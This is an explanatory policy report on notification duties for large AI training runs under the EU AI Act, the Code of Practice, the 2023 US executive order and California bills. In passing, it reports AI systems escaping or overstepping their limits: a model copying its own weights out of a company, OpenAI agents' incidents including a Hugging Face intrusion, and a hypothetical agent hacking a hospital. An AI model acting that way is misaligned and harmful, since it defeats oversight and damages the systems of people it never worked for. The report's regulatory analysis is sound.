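If the European Commission discovers a systemic-risk model that its provider should have reported, it can designate the model itself. The Commission considers that the extra duties then apply from the moment the model met the condition, even if it learned of the model later. When the Commission designates a model that wasn't subject to notification, the duties start only when it informs the provider. Article 52 gives providers of these models a right to ask for reassessment after six months, but does not extend it to providers designated because they failed to notify.

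According to the European Commission's *Article 101* page, the Commission can also fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules on general-purpose models. The maximum is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million, while the €15 million maximum applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. These maximums cover any breach of the rules, but a notice that arrived three days late would presumably attract a far smaller fine, since the Commission has to consider the gravity and duration of the breach. The provider can respond to preliminary findings before the Commission decides, and the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

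The Commission could not fine anyone during the duty's first year. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026.

A company gains fairly little by not notifying, because its other duties apply either way. It does gain secrecy and a period without scrutiny, but how long these last depends on how well the authority can detect unreported runs. Erben and colleagues discuss whistleblower protection and monitoring of large computing clusters as possible methods, and also suggest comparing different measurements of the same run. If the company in the example claimed that its model's size and data implied only 9 × 10^24 FLOP, records showing 16,000 chips at work for 49 days would contradict the claim, unless the company could explain what else the chips had been doing. This check works only after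 the authority has heard of the run, which for an undeclared run would require a tip or information from whoever operates the cluster.

### Attempts to change the threshold

The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), but did not alter this duty. According to the law firm Steptoe, the Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026 and gave organisations more time to prepare for the Act's separate rules on high-risk AI systems, but did not suspend or defer the obligations for general-purpose models. The Commission's consolidated text from the same date marks the passages that the Omnibus changed, and none are in Articles 51 and 52. The threshold is still 10^25 FLOP. Neither article appears to have changed between then and early December 2026.

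The threshold could change without another law. Under Article 51, the Commission "shall" amend it by delegated act, a type of secondary legislation, when this is necessary to keep up with the state of the art. The Commission therefore has a duty to act, but it has considerable freedom to decide when an amendment is necessary.

Pressure to use this power has been building. Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (2025) reported that in July 2025 France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. In February 2026 LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), drawing on an internal note, listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year. Bertuzzi's *AI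 model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that two months later the Commission still had not committed to an update, although observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold in the following months.

A higher threshold would reduce the number of notices, but it would not reliably keep the most important ones. If the Commission raised it tenfold, to 10^26 FLOP, the model in the worked example would fall below it, and so would most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, some of which advanced the frontier. Erben and colleagues propose regular reviews of the threshold, with continuing assessment by regulators and expert groups. Reviews would help if the threshold had become too low, but they would do less about the growing differences in how much compute companies need to reach the same capabilities.

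The Commission may also add benchmarks to the legal test, which would identify capable models more accurately. But a developer can only forecast a model's benchmark scores until it has trained at least part of the model. If high scores replaced compute as the trigger, the Commission would probably receive fewer irrelevant notices, but it would receive most of the relevant ones too late to discuss how the developer should train the model. It could avoid this by keeping a compute threshold for early notice and using benchmarks to decide which models are subject to the heavier duties. Article 51 currently uses one test for both, so a threshold low enough to give officials early warning also puts every model above it in the systemic-risk class unless the developer persuades the Commission otherwise.

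## What the AI Office can do with a notice, and whether the duty binds unreleased models

Once a notice arrives, the AI Office can ask the company questions and request access to the model. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to keep a model off the EU market or fine a company that refuses to answer. The powers the Commission lists do not include ordering a company to stop a training run. The duty to notify probably applies to a model that a company is training for sale in the EU. A company that keeps a model for its own use may not have to notify.

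### What follows a notice under the Code of Practice

The notice contains little more than a compute figure, so the AI Office depends on other documents. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) turns the AI Act's broad duties on risk into reports with deadlines. Only one of the main documents, the Safety and Security Framework, is likely to reach the AI Office before training ends.

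A company's Framework describes how it assesses and reduces the risks from its models. A signatory must confirm its Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before placing the model on the market. Confirming it means obtaining whatever approvals the signatory's own rules require. The signatory must then give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirmation.

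The company in the earlier example committed its chips on 2 March and planned to train from 1 June to about 20 July. If it notified the AI Office on 16 March, the Office would have the Framework by about 20 April, six weeks before training began. If it notified on 14 June, the Framework could arrive as late as 19 July, just as pre-training finished. If it waited until 3 July, the Framework might not arrive until 7 August, more than two weeks after pre-training ended.

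Those dates matter mostly for newcomers. A Framework covers all the models a company is developing, selling or using, so a company that already has one presumably need not write another for its next model. It must review the Framework at least once a year after placing a model on the market, and sooner if it has reason to think the Framework has become inadequate. For an established developer, a notice may therefore give the AI Office no new information except the compute figure.

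In the Framework, a signatory defines tiers for the main risks, based on what a model can do, and forecasts when it will have a model above the highest tier it has reached so far. For example, it could forecast a 60 per cent chance of reaching the next tier for cyberattacks within nine months. It has to justify the forecast, but may give a range and draw on forecasts made with other companies. Officials who received such a forecast shortly before a notice could guess which risk to test for first. They would have to connect the two themselves, because the forecast concerns the company's future models in general and need not identify the one in training.

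A signatory must also explain in the Framework whether governments or other outsiders influence its decisions to continue developing a model, and by what process. It may answer that they don't.

During development, signatories test the model at points they have chosen in advance, such as particular dates, stages or amounts of compute. These tests can be automated and need not meet the Code's full standards for testing. If the company in the example tested its model after every 5 × 10^24 FLOP, it would run a test about every nine days, or five before the end of pre-training. Depending on the results, it might have to test more thoroughly or carry out a full risk assessment. It may continue development only if it finds the risks acceptable, but it makes that judgement itself, and the Code doesn't require it to send the AI Office the results at the time.

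Signatories have to keep a detailed description of the model's architecture and of their evaluations, including the results, and provide it to the AI Office on request. Even a bare notice is useful, because officials who know that a run is under way know when to ask for this description.

The last and fullest account is the Model Report, which a signatory must send by the time it places the model on the market. It must cover the architecture, the training method and data, the security measures and the results of relevant evaluations, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation. It must also justify in detail the company's view that the risks are acceptable. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company may send the full report up to 15 business days late, as long as it provides an interim version with its reasons for proceeding.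 A company that released its model on 2 November could therefore send the full evaluation results around 23 November, three weeks after the public began using the model.

The AI Office may learn more about a model in training from the report on its predecessor. In each Model Report, a company outlines how it intends to develop the model over the next six months and how its more advanced models may differ. It must update the report at least every six months for its most capable models on the market, with some exceptions, such as when it will release a stronger model within a month. A developer that already sells a leading model in the EU therefore has to give the AI Office a rough description of its upcoming models, whatever the deadline for the next notice. A newcomer training its first systemic-risk model has no earlier report that would include such a description.

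The AI Office can also receive reports of serious incidents during training, because signatories commit to tracking and reporting incidents throughout a model's life. The shortest deadline is two days, for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The European Commission counts both the theft of a model's parameters and a model copying its own parameters out of the company as serious incidents.

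Companies that have not signed the Code must show by other means that they comply with the Act. The Commission suggests they compare their own measures with those in the Code. It warns they may receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because officials will know less about how they work.

### Supervision in 2025 and 2026

During the duty's first year, the Commission could not yet fine anyone, but it could decide whether a model belonged in the systemic-risk class. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the AI Office received information from developers and held "technical compliance dialogues" with them about how they assess and reduce risks. Most of the relevant developers had signed the Code. The AI Office regards these dialogues as its first choice and planned to intensify them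 after August 2026, using its formal powers where they were not enough.

Dialogue suits early notice quite well because an official can raise a concern about a planned training run without having to prove that the company has broken a rule, and the company can still change its plans. But the Commission does not say which companies took part, whether the discussions covered models still in training, or whether any company changed a model as a result.

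The enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) says they made Brussels "the world's top AI regulator". The Commission can now request information, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, require a company to reduce risks, and restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also impose fines, and Stan reports that refusing to answer a request for information is enough to justify one.

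The powers to restrict, withdraw or recall a model all concern its availability on the market. While a model is still in training, the powers to request information and access are more useful, and perhaps so is the power to require measures against risk. A credible warning that the Commission would keep the finished model off the market might also influence a company, if officials gave it early enough.

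Stan writes that the Commission can evaluate models before release. The Commission appears to agree. Its guidelines refer to requests for access throughout a model's life, which the Commission considers to start with the large pre-training run. A company that wanted to refuse access could argue that the Act did not yet apply to its model.

The AI Office's evaluation unit has only 36 staff, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Kumar and Manning forecast 103 to 306 models above the threshold by the end of 2028, or roughly three to eight for each person now in the unit. Many of those models will be well behind the frontier by then, and officials can ignore most of them. But a notice with no release date and no description of the model's expected abilities gives officials little basis for choosing which models to examine. Outside testers may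 not be able to make up for the small staff. In 2025 the Commission described the field of external evaluators as still developing, and expected their methods to be inconsistent at first.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a partner in a firm that represents developers of general-purpose models, had found supervision very cooperative until then. The requests showed that the AI Office now expected companies to have checked whether their models carry systemic risk, prepared their documents, and either signed the Code or found another way to comply. The office also asked developers of systemic-risk models about their duties to assess and reduce risks.

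The AI Office could uncover a missing notice by requiring a company to explain how it classified its models, because the company would find it hard to overlook a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. This approach works best for models that officials already know about, and less well for a model in training that the company has never mentioned.

For those models, insiders may be a better source. The AI Office has opened channels for complaints from the public, for companies that build on other developers' models, and for whistleblowers. Gao says the whistleblower tool lets people who work with AI providers report possible violations securely and confidentially. An engineer who knew that their company had started a large run without giving notice could use it during the run.

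On 11 September, after several incidents involving OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told journalists that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". He added that the Commission was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, writes that the Commission had not previously raised a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents. But a recall could not have removed the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face intrusion, because OpenAI had never put it on the market.

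Outsiders cannot tell how well the duty to notify is working. The European Commission does not appear to have published the number of notices it has received, how many arrived before training ended, or the list of systemic-risk models that Article 52 requires. Confidentiality might justify leaving unannounced models off the list. It is a weaker reason for leaving off models already on sale, although a company might object that a listing would reveal something about its training compute. A count of notices sent before, during and after pre-training would reveal very little confidential information, and it would show whether companies follow the Commission's reading of the deadline.

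### Whether the duty applies before release

Several passages in the AI Act suggest that a company has no duties while developing a model. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development from the Act until the company places the model on the market or puts it into service. The definition of a general-purpose AI model in Article 3(63) leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before market placement. Under recital 97, in the Act's preamble, developers' obligations should apply once their models are on the market. Taken literally, these passages would let a company train a model with far more than 10^25 FLOP and tell the Commission nothing until the company was ready to put the model on the market.

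Article 52 is hard to reconcile with the literal reading, because it requires notice once a developer knows that its model "will" meet the condition. Under that reading, the word could still cover a model that is already on the market, and so already subject to the Act, but has not yet met the condition. For example, a company might release a model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and later plan enough extra training to take it over the threshold. The company would then know in advance that the model would meet the condition.

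But legislators are very unlikely to have written the rule for this unusual case alone. Recital 112 describes notice as a way for the AI Office to anticipate releases, which it could not do if companies notified it only when they released their models.

The recitals can't decide the matter by themselves because, as Pistillo notes, citing EU case law, a recital can help to interpret a rule but cannot override it. A court would therefore have to reconcile Article 2(8) with Article 52. It could reason that Article 2(8) leaves companies free to research as they like, while Article 52 only makes them disclose what they plan to sell. It could also treat Article 52 as the more specific rule, which would prevail over the general exclusion in Article 2(8). Either reading seems better than one that leaves recital 112 with almost no purpose.

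Under the Act's preamble, developers should assess and reduce systemic risks throughout a model's life, which the Commission reads as including pre-training. But when the Commission asked for the first notices in August 2025, it referred to models that companies were developing "with a view to placing the model on the market".

That phrase makes the duty depend partly on what the company intends. A company could train a model, decide later whether to sell it, and claim that during training it had no plans to do so. If it then released the model, it would notify the AI Office long after making its decisions about data and design. Product plans, contracts with customers or a record of selling every previous model would be evidence against that claim, but the AI Office would have to obtain it and might not know that the model existed.

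### Models that a company keeps for itself

Pistillo separates the duties that apply before a model's release from the question of whether the Act covers a model that only its developer uses. Pistillo gives arguments on both sides of that question and concludes that it remains open.

The argument for excluding unreleased models starts from Article 2(1), which lists whom the Act applies to. The list includes companies that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, but for general-purpose models it mentions only placing on the market. A system is a model combined with other components, such as an interface and tools. So a company whose staff use its own model may have put a system into service, but it has not obviously placed a model on the market. Article 3(63) and recital 97 fit this reading.

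One reply is to read "placing on the market" broadly. The Act's definition is based on supplying a model for use on the Union market in the course of a commercial activity, even free of charge. The EU's general guide to product rules describes commercial activity as providing goods in a business-related context, and its deforestation regulation includes goods that a trader uses in its own business. By analogy, a company that gave its staff a model to work with would be placing it on the market.

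Pistillo admits that this reading strains the natural meaning of the words and would remove most of the difference between placing something on the market and putting it into service. Pistillo also cites the Commission's guidelines, which include some internal use among their examples of placing a model on the market. But that example covers only cases where the company needs the model to supply others with a product or service, or where its use affects people's rights in the Union.

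Pistillo finds another argument more persuasive. Under recital 97, when a developer builds its own model into its own AI system and puts that system into service, the model counts as placed on the market. The Act defines putting into service to include supplying a system for the company's "own use in the Union". Staff rarely use a bare model, because to write code or run experiments it needs an interface, tools and permission to act, which together make it part of a system. If this argument is right, most models in serious internal use would come under the Act, at least where staff in the EU used them.

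The case that the duty binds unreleased models is weakened by a further sentence in the same recital, which Pistillo mentions in a footnote. Under that sentence, a developer's obligations should not apply if it uses its model purely for internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A company could claim this exemption for a model that summarises meetings, but would struggle to claim it for one that writes the code for its main product.

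Pistillo also argues that excluding internal general-purpose models, and the systems built on them, would not fit the Act's purpose. The Act would still apply to internal systems that use narrower and usually less dangerous models, but not to what may be the most advanced models in existence. Pistillo cites an estimate by METR that in early 2026 companies' internal models were on average about two months ahead of their public ones. This argument is a good reason for legislators to cover internal models, but weaker evidence that they did so. Pistillo acknowledges that some lawyers see the rules for general-purpose models as a lighter version of the rules for systems, in which case the gap might be consistent with the rest of the Act.

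Even if internal use is generally covered, Article 2(6) exempts models that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. Pistillo reads this exemption narrowly, because recital 25 treats product-oriented research separately. Pistillo borrows a definition from the EU's rules on chemicals, where scientific research means work under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year. The AI equivalent might be training a small model with a deliberate flaw to see whether safety training removes it. Research into using chips more efficiently would count as product-oriented. The analogy has limits, since some pure science is done on an enormous scale, such as the experiments at the Large Hadron Collider, and a discovery about how models work may later help a company build a better one.

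### Testing the arguments on an unsold model

If the company in the example finishes training its 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP model but never sells it, whether it had to notify the Commission may depend on what else it does with the model.

If a company only tests a model and then stores the weights, the duty to notify probably doesn't apply, although someone could still steal the weights. Even Pistillo's preferred argument leaves such a model outside the Act, because the company has not put any system into service.

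The case for notice is much stronger if engineers in the company's Paris office use the model to write software that the company sells in Europe, because the company has then put a system into service for its own use in the Union, and the work is arguably essential to a product for third parties. It is less clear when the notice would be due. Pistillo thinks development before the first internal use arguably falls outside the Act, and that it is uncertain whether this includes pre-training. The company might therefore owe a notice only once its engineers started using the model. That could still be before training ended, as when Anthropic's staff used snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6, but it would be too late to affect the pre-training run. If the company had planned the internal use from the start, the Commission's argument about models planned for sale would also support an earlier notice.

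The hardest case is a model that only staff in the United States use, to help build the next model. The research exemption would not apply, because the work is aimed at a product. If the company sells the next model in Europe, the older one may have been essential to providing it. But the company has not used the older model in the EU, and Pistillo accepts that the meaning of "in the Union" is unclear. The Act also covers systems outside the EU whose output people use inside it, and that output might include research results sent to a European office. However, the duty to notify applies to models, not systems. The company would therefore have a good argument for not notifying the Commission of the older model. It would have to notify the Commission of the next model if it passed the threshold, but the notice would not have to mention the model that helped to build it.

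The gap is smaller if the Commission is right that everything a developer makes from one large pre-training run is the same model. If a company sold one version in the EU and kept a stronger one for itself, both would be part of a model on the market, and the company's duties would cover the stronger version too. The Code requires the Model Report to describe the versions in use as well as those on sale. So if OpenAI built its Internal Model 1 from the same pre-training run as a model it sells in the EU, the Act should apply to both. If OpenAI trained Internal Model 1 separately, the Act probably did not require a notice.

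A company could therefore avoid early notice for its most advanced work by giving an internal model its own pre-training run and using it only outside the EU. Another large run is expensive, so few companies would do this just to avoid sending a compute figure, but some might do it for other reasons, such as keeping a powerful research model away from competitors. The Commission has said it will review its guidelines as developers gain experience with them, and it could use a review to state when it expects notice of a model for internal use. Companies that disagreed could take the question to the Court of Justice.

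## The United States' 2023 order to report planned training runs

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies that were training very large models or intended to. The requirement applied whether or not a company meant to sell its model. The department sent out one compulsory survey and proposed a permanent rule, but President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, before the department finalized the rule.

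### What companies had to report

Section 4.2 of the order, as printed in the Federal Register (2023), covered companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, "potential dual-use foundation models". The order defined these as models with at least tens of billions of parameters, trained on broad data and useful for many purposes, that do well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its examples of such tasks were helping non-experts to make biological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. As in the EU, a developer couldn't avoid the definition by adding safeguards.

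These companies had to describe any current or planned training and how they protected it against sophisticated attackers. They had to state who owned and held each model's weights and how the weights were protected. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour, and what they had done to improve those results. Until the National Institute of Standards and Technology wrote guidance on such tests, companies had to include any they had run on biological weapons, on finding and exploiting software flaws, on influencing real or virtual events, and on models copying themselves.

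Section 4.2 of the order requires companies to report their red-team test results and security measures, but sets no minimum standard for either. Heim and Koessler's paper and a summary by the law firm Covington, *Biden Administration Releases Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2023), both overstate this section by describing the order as requiring red-team tests.

The order's provisional threshold was 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's. The example company's model, at 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP, would have used about a quarter of the computing needed to trigger a report. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA or proteins, the threshold was 10^23, which the 16,000 chips in the earlier example would reach in a little over four hours.

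Covington read the order as covering only models that met both the definition and the threshold. This complicates early notice, because a company can't know before a run whether the finished model will be good at dangerous tasks. The word "potential" in the order reduced this problem, but companies still had to judge how much potential was enough.

Owners of large computing clusters also had to report each cluster's location and computing power. This separate requirement applied to clusters with a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations a second, or about 100,000 of the chips in the example. At 40 per cent of its peak, such a cluster would take 29 days to perform 10^26 operations. Officials could therefore learn that a company was able to train a reportable model even if it had not reported a plan to do so.

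The order also directed the department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models that could be used in cyberattacks. That part relied on a national emergency over foreign hacking that was declared in 2015 and had been extended since.

### The Defense Production Act

Congress had passed no law requiring such reports, so Biden relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president act to ensure that American industry can supply the national defence. The president can obtain information from "any person" by regulation, subpoena or other means, where necessary or appropriate to administer the Act. This power expressly covers information for studies of whether industry can support national defence.

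Critics said the order stretched the Defense Production Act, which Congress wrote to help the government obtain goods. The order used the law in peacetime to monitor a largely civilian technology, including its safety tests.

In its proposed rule (Federal Register, 2024), the Commerce Department explained why it wanted these reports. It argued that makers of military equipment, signals intelligence devices and cybersecurity software already used AI and would need the most capable models to remain competitive. The government therefore had to know who was building such models, whether they were reliable enough for military products, and how well companies protected them against sabotage. The department justified asking about biological tests by saying that the government also had to prepare the defence industry for enemies who might use the models to develop weapons.

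The critics have a point about purpose, since the same reasoning would let the government demand regular reports on almost anything an army might buy. But the Act's wording on information is very broad, and surveying AI companies is closer to an industry study than ordering them to change a product would be. Because the order relied on this Act, the department had to justify each question on national defence grounds. Neither section 4.2 nor the proposed rule allowed it to delay a training run or attach conditions to one.

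### The Commerce Department's proposed rule

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which also administers export controls, issued the proposal in September 2024. Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting* (2024) describes the reporting as mandatory for both AI developers and computing providers. The proposal applied to American citizens, residents and companies, including their foreign branches, and to anyone located in the United States.

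The proposal made compute the only trigger for a notice about a model. Anyone conducting a training run of more than 10^26 operations, or planning one within six months, would have to email the bureau by the next quarterly date (15 January, 15 April, 15 July or 15 October). The bureau would then send detailed questions on the order's three subjects. The company would have 30 days to answer, 14 days to correct incomplete answers, and seven days to respond to any request for clarification.

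The bureau could also ask for other information on a model's safety and reliability, or on risks to national security. The proposal lists this information among the items that the order "mandates", but the order names only the other three. Officials who wanted to ask about training data or internal use would have found this item the most useful.

Suppose a company plans to start a run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP on 1 June, using 120,000 of the chips in the earlier example. The run would take about 29 days. If the company settled the plan on 2 March, it would have to notify the bureau by 15 April. If the bureau sent its questions on 22 April, the company's answers would be due on 22 May, ten days before training began.

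If the company settled the plan on 16 April instead, its next notice would be due on 15 July, two weeks after the run had ended. The EU's deadline, as the Commission interprets it, would be 30 April. Few companies could secure 120,000 chips at six weeks' notice, so a decision this late would be rare. But a company that wanted to delay its notice could have claimed that its plans were still unsettled in mid-April. A simple fix would have been to require companies to give notice a fixed number of days before any run that their last quarterly report had left out.

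In other respects the quarterly schedule was better than a single notice. A company that doubled the size of a planned run would have had to report the change in its next notice, which the EU's rules do not clearly require. For seven quarters after a notice, a company with nothing further to report had to confirm this every quarter. A false confirmation is harder to excuse than a missed notice, which a company can explain as an oversight.

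The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models or clusters, and it expected the survey to take 5,000 hours a year in total. With 15 companies, each would spend about 333 hours, or roughly eight weeks of one employee's time, which is trivial for a company that can afford such a large training run. The bureau said that the model threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use", so nearly all the early notices would have concerned models that did not yet exist.

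The bureau invited comments until 11 October 2024, particularly on the quarterly schedule, the thresholds, and how it should collect and store the information. *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* (Omaar, 2024), a response from the think tank Center for Data Innovation, questioned using computing thresholds to decide who must report.

### The danger of a leak

The bureau conceded that the information it stored would be "extremely sensitive". A description of how a company guards its weights would help someone planning to steal them, and the test results would show a thief which model was worth stealing. Rivals would like to know the size and date of a company's next training run. A government file with all of this for up to 15 companies would be a more attractive target than any one company's records, and the companies could do little to protect it.

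The Defense Production Act forbids officials to publish such information unless the president decides that withholding it would harm national defence. This ban does not stop an intruder from stealing the information or an employee from leaking it illegally. The proposal also had companies email their quarterly notices. The first email could be brief, and the bureau could require a safer channel for the detailed answers, but even a brief notice might reveal that a company was planning a run of more than 10^26 operations by October.

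METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives more recent evidence of how much information companies want to protect. METR had wide access to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR could not clearly describe some of the redactions without revealing what they covered.

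A government could limit what it stores by using an arrangement like METR's. Officials could receive a short notice, read the detailed documents at the company and keep only their conclusions. However, a company may call too much secret, and in METR's case Anthropic decided what to redact. In an emergency, such as an unknown AI agent breaking into a hospital's systems, officials would also want to search their own files immediately, and their conclusions might not be enough to identify which unreleased models could have done it.

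The bureau's proposal partly matched this arrangement by separating a short notice from the detailed questions. It could have gone further by asking about security in person instead of in writing, because a written account of a company's defences is the riskiest part of the file and the part that goes out of date fastest.

### What the government collected before the order ended

On 26 January 2024, 88 days after Biden signed the order and before the rule was in place, the bureau issued a compulsory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning potential dual-use foundation models. The Federal Register notice mentions companies that had already submitted complete answers, but does not state how many there were or what they reported. The answers did not become public when the order ended, because the confidentiality requirement comes from the Defense Production Act.

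Because of that secrecy, the survey's value is unknown. It did show that a government with a broad power to demand information could question the leading companies within three months, without a new statute. But the survey depended on officials knowing which companies to ask, while the permanent rule would have required companies to identify themselves.

The rule never took effect. The legal database AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* still listed it as a proposal in November 2024, and the 2023 order's rescission two months later removed the instruction the rule was based on. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 executive order is meant to expand government oversight of frontier models but makes that oversight voluntary.

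### What a threshold of 10^26 would have missed

The threshold was high when Biden set it, and for some time it covered almost no models. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* stated in February 2025 that no known model had crossed it. By October 2025, outside analysts thought a few had, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

Most of the Claude models released in 2026 stayed below the threshold, as Kaplan reported, though it would have covered more frontier models each year if they had kept growing. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, backslashN (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that in many cases the models used "considerably less", and adds that Anthropic has clarified that the figure includes post-training. The models would therefore have stayed below the threshold even under a rule that, like the bureau's, counted reinforcement learning.

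Anthropic has not said which models these were. In a reply to backslashN, the commenter Vladimir Nesov guesses that Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.8 were below 10^26, and that the Mythos and Fable models, and probably Opus 5.5, were above it. If he is right, the American rule would have covered Anthropic's strongest models but missed many of the others, including Opus 4.6, which Anthropic's staff were using while it was still in training.

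If that guess is right, the threshold still had some value in 2026, since Anthropic would have had to report the run that produced Mythos Preview. The threshold works less well as a measure of danger, because a model does not become safer when its developer finds a way to train it with less compute. If the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year, a model that needed 10^26 operations in 2023 would need about 1.1 × 10^25 in 2025 and 3.7 × 10^24 in 2026, which is below even the EU's threshold.

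The duty to report clusters would have filled part of the gap. Anthropic would presumably have had to report its largest clusters whatever it trained on them, but a smaller company might not have. With 50,000 of the chips in the example, half the number needed to reach the cluster threshold, it could have completed a run of 5 × 10^25 operations in 29 days without reporting the cluster or the model. backslashN has a similar worry about international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters. If capable models need less computing than governments assumed, companies and states that are some way behind can train them on unmonitored hardware.

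Biden's order partly addressed this by requiring the Commerce Secretary to update the thresholds regularly. But each update risks requiring too many notices or too few. A threshold of 10^25 operations would have covered more Claude models than 10^26 did, but also many models that were by then well behind the frontier.

California's 2025 law also uses 10^26 operations to define a frontier model. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, the department must recommend whether to update that definition by 1 January 2027 and every year after. It must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law covers them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. Compute satisfies all three criteria well, which helps explain why lawmakers keep using it even as it becomes a poorer guide to what a model can do.

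### Attaching the duty to companies

Some critics oppose basing regulation on individual models. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that the frontier moves so quickly that a threshold based on a model's characteristics soon covers far more models, including those of smaller firms that may be unable to comply. It favours "entity-based regulation", which applies to companies based on their own characteristics.

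The events of 2026 strengthen the case for company-based rules, though partly for the opposite reason. Important models stayed under the threshold of 10^26 operations, but a test based on company size would have easily covered their developer. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, estimates that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure from July to September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. No gain in training efficiency would bring a company of that size below a plausible size limit.

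A dollar limit also goes out of date. Michigan's House Bill 4668 would cover any company that spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model, according to the Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*. By You's figures, Anthropic spends $100 million in about a day. A company that spends that much in a year would be very far from the frontier by this measure, and the bill would cover more such companies as spending grows.

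Revenue is easier to check than spending, but a revenue test can miss newcomers. Most of the duties in California's law apply only to developers that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million of revenue in the previous calendar year and have a model whose training takes more than 10^26 operations. A start-up that had raised several billion dollars and sold nothing would be exempt from most of the law even if it were training the strongest model in the world. Requiring both tests keeps the weakness of each, because a developer below either threshold is exempt from those duties. Requiring only one of the two would leave fewer gaps and cover more companies.

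Even a good company test determines only who has to report. The law must still identify which training runs matter, because a large developer starts many and most are small experiments. It could require each covered company to report any run that will use more than a set share of the company's yearly compute. A company running 120,000 of the example chips all year, at 40 per cent of their peak, would perform about 1.5 × 10^27 operations. With a 2 per cent share, it would have to report any run above 3 × 10^25, including many that the 10^26 threshold missed. But if the company's computing grew tenfold, the cut-off would rise to 3 × 10^26 and those runs would again go unreported.

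A more durable rule would require each covered company to report its few largest planned runs every year, along with any model it expected to be its most capable, regardless of compute. The second requirement relies on the company's own forecast, which is hard to check in advance. Officials could later compare the forecast with the finished model's test results, and a developer that repeatedly failed to predict its own best models would have to explain why.

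Reports about a whole company could also include facts that a notice about a single model would not. Anthropic, for example, has voluntarily published measures of how much of its AI research AI performs, how well it oversees its agents, and how it divides its computing between activities. Officials might learn from such figures that a company was moving resources to an unannounced project. Rivals could also use them, so requiring companies to report them in detail would make the government's file even more valuable to steal.

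Officials may not hear about the right events even when a law covers the right company. OpenAI is large enough to pass any of these tests, but California said that the Hugging Face intrusion did not meet the reporting threshold in its law, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

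## American bills that moved the duty from training to release

In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to do safety work before they began training a frontier model. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the next month. SB 53, which California adopted in 2025, requires most of its disclosures when a company releases a model. Several federal bills and drafts followed in 2026, and none is known to require notice of a planned training run.

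### What SB 1047 required before training

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, while the federal order on planned training runs was in force, and used the same threshold of 10^26 operations. Unlike the order, which mainly required companies to provide information, the bill would have required them to take particular precautions. The state would have learned about their models mostly as a by-product.

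The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) describes the bill as it stood in March 2024. Before training, a developer had to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination". To make one, it had to reasonably exclude the possibility that the model would have a hazardous capability or come close to one, even after outside experts modified it. Hazardous capabilities included helping someone cause mass casualties with a biological weapon or do $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. A developer that made the determination had to certify it under penalty of perjury, with its reasons, to a new state body, the Frontier Model Division.

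A developer that couldn't rule out such a capability could usually still train the model. It first had to protect the model against theft, make sure it could shut the model down, follow official guidance and industry best practice, and give the Division a written safety and security protocol that specified its tests. It could not start training if an unreasonable risk remained that someone, or the model itself, would use a hazardous capability to cause critical harm. The company made that judgement itself, so the bill did not require prior approval.

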